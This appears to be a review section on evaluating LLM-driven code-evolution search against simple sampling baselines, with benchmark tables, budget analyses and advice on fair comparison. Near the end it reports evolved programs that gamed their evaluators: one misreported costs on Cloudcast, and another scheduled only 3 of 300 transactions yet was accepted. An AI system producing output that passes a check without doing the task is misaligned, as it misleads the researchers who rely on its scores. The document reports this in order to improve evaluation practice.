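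Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TurboEvolve*, changed the loop so that the language model writes up to seven different programs in one reply. The loop asks for more programs when progress stalls. They gave each system they compared the same amount of money for language model calls and ran it five times. TurboEvolve had the best result in 15 of 16 combinations of task and language model.

Writing several programs in one reply uses fewer resources per program, so TurboEvolve could have won just by testing more of them. To check this, Yang and colleagues compared it with separate calls that used the same context, and stopped both after about 800 programs. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, joint replies averaged 0.331 and separate calls 0.347. The standard deviations were only 0.003 and 0.004, so the difference on this problem is very likely real.

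### Simple sampling on nine problems

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much of this machinery is necessary. They took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave each method $20 per problem to spend on Gemini 2.5 models. They had no access to AlphaEvolve, so they ran ShinkaEvolve instead, which completed 500 to 800 steps on that budget.

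The first simple method repeatedly sends the language model the same prompt and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, works in rounds of 20 programs. Each new prompt includes three programs from the previous round, chosen at random from those that ran successfully. After ten rounds, it starts over. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when it builds a prompt.

The table shows six of the nine problems. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

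| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's overlap problem | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Heilbronn problem | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
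| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat them on four and two, respectively. Two of the six results against ShinkaEvolve were ties, and the average ranks of sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve were almost equal, at 1.83 and 1.89. With only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, these two methods seem about equally good at this budget.

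The kissing problem is strong evidence that the search itself matters. Both simple methods found 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger, so the gap could come from the budget, the prompt or the evolutionary loop. But in AlphaEvolve's own test, removing evolution hurt results on this kind of problem, so the loop probably contributed. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often write out the sphere positions directly and don't at first try to extend known arrangements. Independent samples can't build on one another to overcome this.

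Sequential sampling also did well in machine-learning competitions. Given 24 hours per contest, it beat AIDE, a system designed for such contests, in six out of ten. Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step that repairs faulty programs, because first attempts almost never ran.

### What an independent sample contains

Random search over hyperparameters draws values without any knowledge of which ones work. A language model has been trained on a vast amount of code and mathematics, so even the first program it samples is likely to use a standard optimisation method and a sensible starting point. Sampling programs blindly is far less productive, as AutoML-Zero showed.

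Each sampled program can also run its own search. Gideoni and colleagues let every program run for up to five minutes, so 2,000 samples could use 167 hours of computing. Independent sampling stops programs from building on one another, but they still draw on the language model's knowledge and can still search internally. Its success therefore doesn't show that blind search is enough. Random architectures similarly do well mainly in search spaces that people have designed well.

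### The formulation and the starting point

The uncertainty inequality limits how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mix of waves, can both stop being negative. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on the constant in the inequality. AlphaEvolve searched among functions of the form

$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2} \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\big),$$

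where the $H_{4n}$ are fixed polynomials and the search adjusts the numbers $\alpha_n$. It lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues extended the sum to $n = 7$, which allows a larger class of functions. They also rescaled the polynomials, whose large coefficients would otherwise have caused numerical errors. With the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482. This improvement is about twenty times AlphaEvolve's, and it came from people changing the problem.

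Later results on the same inequality weaken the view that the loop hardly matters. Yang and colleagues list an AlphaEvolve result of 0.3216, so 0.3482 was far from the limit. In their own tests, all systems used Gemini 3 Flash and the same evaluator, but their best results ranged from 0.3288 to 0.3653. The language model mattered too, as OpenEvolve's best result improved from 0.3581 to 0.3344 when they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash.

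People can also change what the language model has to write. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) ask it for three functions instead of a complete search program. The first creates a starting arrangement, the second improves an arrangement, and the third disturbs one by a chosen amount. A fixed procedure called basin-hopping uses these functions to improve several starting arrangements and keeps the best. It then repeatedly disturbs and improves that arrangement, accepting a result only if it is at least as good. The disturbances go from large to tiny, and then the cycle starts again.

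ImprovEvolve packed 11 hexagons into a larger one with a side length of 3.9245. An ordinary code-evolution system with the same evolutionary settings and time limits reached 3.9296, and AlphaEvolve had reached 3.9301. But other researchers had already found 3.9249 by giving a careful formulation of the problem to general-purpose solvers, without evolving any code. ImprovEvolve's side length is only 0.0004 shorter than theirs.

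An expert then made a few small edits to the evolved program, including a different optimisation routine. For 23 hexagons, the edits reduced the side length from 5.4848 to 5.4000, below the best known value of about 5.413, so the record came from both the search and the expert's edits.

Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. In circle packing, once the centres are fixed, finding the best radii $r_i$ is a simple linear problem. Each radius can be at most the distance from the circle's centre to the nearest wall, and two circles can't overlap, so $r_i + r_j \le d_{ij}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their centres. With a helper function that solves this problem, the search has to choose only the 52 coordinates of the centres instead of 78 numbers. When Gideoni and colleagues put such a function in the prompt, 1,000 independent samples were enough to match ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598.

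The starting program can also make a search's result worse. All three ShinkaEvolve runs that began with a minimal program reached 2.63598. When the starting program arranged the circles in rings, two of three runs scored lower.

### Keeping only the best program

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) take a position between the two views. Their method asks a language model for, say, 512 separate edits to the best program so far. The best of the edited programs replaces the current one if it scores at least as well. The method has no islands and doesn't try to preserve variety.

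With an open model of 20 billion parameters, this method reached 2.635983 on circle packing after about 7,200 programs and less than five hours on eight GPUs. The margin over the best published result was less than 0.00000001, too small to matter, but the result shows that a very simple loop can match elaborate ones. Repeatedly editing the original program did worse, so selection helps on this problem. On Erdős's overlap problem, the method reached 0.380898, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. Beck and colleagues also tried adding separate populations, varied examples and feedback from running the code, but none gave a significant advantage.

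The effect of the starting information depended on the problem. Removing the hints and the initial program made no difference on circle packing but made the results on Erdős's problem substantially worse. On sums and differences of sets, the method reached only 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The initial program there considered only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets can contain numbers in the millions. When Beck and colleagues used a different language model, removed the initial program and added a note about what good sets look like, the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. Because they made these changes together, the note's own contribution is unclear.

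Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 versions of the search loop on 12 combinations of language model and problem, generating over 3.1 million programs. Their baseline also edits only the best program so far. They ran the baseline 30 or 100 times per combination and each alternative five times. They then repeatedly drew five baseline runs at random and counted how often the best of them matched the best of an alternative's five runs.

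In 360 such comparisons, about 18 would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so Gupta and colleagues also compared each loop with the baseline across all 12 combinations. No loop was reliably best. Some exploration or tree search helped in some cases, but versions close to the full OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler ones. The runs were fairly short, at 160 to 1,600 programs each, and the largest language model had 120 billion parameters, so longer runs with a leading model could give different results.

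The same experiments showed that early progress predicts the final result. Starting several loops, dropping the weak ones and giving their budget to the rest worked better than committing to one loop picked at random. Successive halving uses the same idea to choose hyperparameters.

### How luck affects the ranking

Gideoni and colleagues also searched for agent scaffolds, programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer one question. Each candidate answered the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics contest three times, and the winner then answered the 2025 questions. The accuracy of every scaffold found by search fell by more than 10 percentage points. A handwritten scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer lost about 5 points and did best on the 2025 questions.

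Chance can explain much of the extra fall. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that, for a scaffold of this kind, each question needs more than 60 repetitions to reduce the standard deviation of the accuracy to 0.5 points. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is. Retesting the promising scaffolds on more answers helped independent sampling find a better one, which roughly equalled the handwritten scaffold.

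Luck also affects comparisons between whole systems. In September 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran EvoX, OpenEvolve and another system, AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 steps per run. On Cloudcast, a task about copying data between cloud regions at low cost, the order changed with the number of runs:

| Cloudcast score (thousandths, higher is better) | One run, on average | Best of 40 runs |
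|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

Rankings can reverse like this because the best of many runs depends on the spread of scores as well as their average. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 40 runs is about $\mu + 2.16\,\sigma$ on average. A system with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 2 would reach about 84, while one with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 6 would reach about 88. The first system is therefore the better choice for someone who can do only one run, and the second for someone who can do 40.

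EvoX's lead on Cloudcast may be partly false, because the same researchers later found that its top program misreported costs. The Heilbronn problem gives a more reliable comparison, since its evaluator checks every output. AdaEvolve led there on a single run, 0.0304 to 0.0296, but EvoX led on the best of 40 runs, 0.0352 to 0.0350.

The best way to divide a budget into runs also varied between systems. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about placing language models on GPUs, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. A comparison that fixes one division in advance can therefore favour one system.

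### Counting tokens instead of programs

Most comparisons give each method the same number of programs, although some programs take far more computing to write. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) measured the difference. A program from one of the three evolutionary systems took 23,000 to 34,000 tokens on average, because the prompt contains earlier programs, while an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of programs, evolution therefore gets nearly six times as many tokens.

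With GPT-5 mini and equal tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and system, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Its average lead was 8.5% with equal numbers of programs and 6.9% with equal tokens, so switching to tokens made only a modest difference. Oved and colleagues nevertheless present the equal-token results as evidence that the usual comparison by number of programs creates much of evolution's advantage.

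Checking the programs made a much bigger difference. AdaEvolve had appeared to score five times as high as sampling on a task about scheduling database transactions, but its winning program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and the evaluator had accepted it. Excluding such programs reduced the lead to 2%. Only 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task ended with such a program, but choosing the best of many runs will select one whenever it occurs.

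A lead of a few per cent can also matter more than it seems. In circle packing, two of the systems beat sampling by 4%, whereas AlphaEvolve beat the previous record by only 0.07%. A result 4% below 2.636 is about 2.53, well short of that earlier record.

Evolution's lead over sampling also depended on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lead averaged 30% on three systems tasks and was 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, where it had been at most 5% with GPT-5 mini. At the largest budget in the main comparison, sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still getting better, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution more.

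### What a fair comparison must report

A comparison of search loops should use the same language model, evaluator and background information for every method, and state all three. It should also include two simple baselines, independent sampling and repeated editing of the best program. The first shows what the language model can do without building on earlier programs, and the second shows how much the simplest form of selection adds. Without the second, an elaborate system may get credit for an advantage that comes from selection alone.

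The budget should include tokens, money and evaluator time. Token counts alone are imperfect because providers usually charge less for text in the prompt than for text the model writes, and even less for repeated prompts. Gideoni and colleagues add that tuning a system's settings should count towards its search budget. Reporting results at several budgets, with the number of runs and the spread of their results, lets readers see whether the ranking would hold at their own budget. Researchers should also rerun the winning programs from every method to check that they do the whole task.

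None of this shows how much work people did before the search began. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) asked Google DeepMind to publish how much human time and computing it had used and how many attempts it had made with different settings, for failures as well as successes. By then, the company had described the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set records but not the more than 37 on which it didn't. Davis also asked whether the team had tried the kissing problem in dimensions other than 11. A record after one attempt would be much better evidence that the gain came from the search than the same record after months of adjusting the prompt and evaluator.
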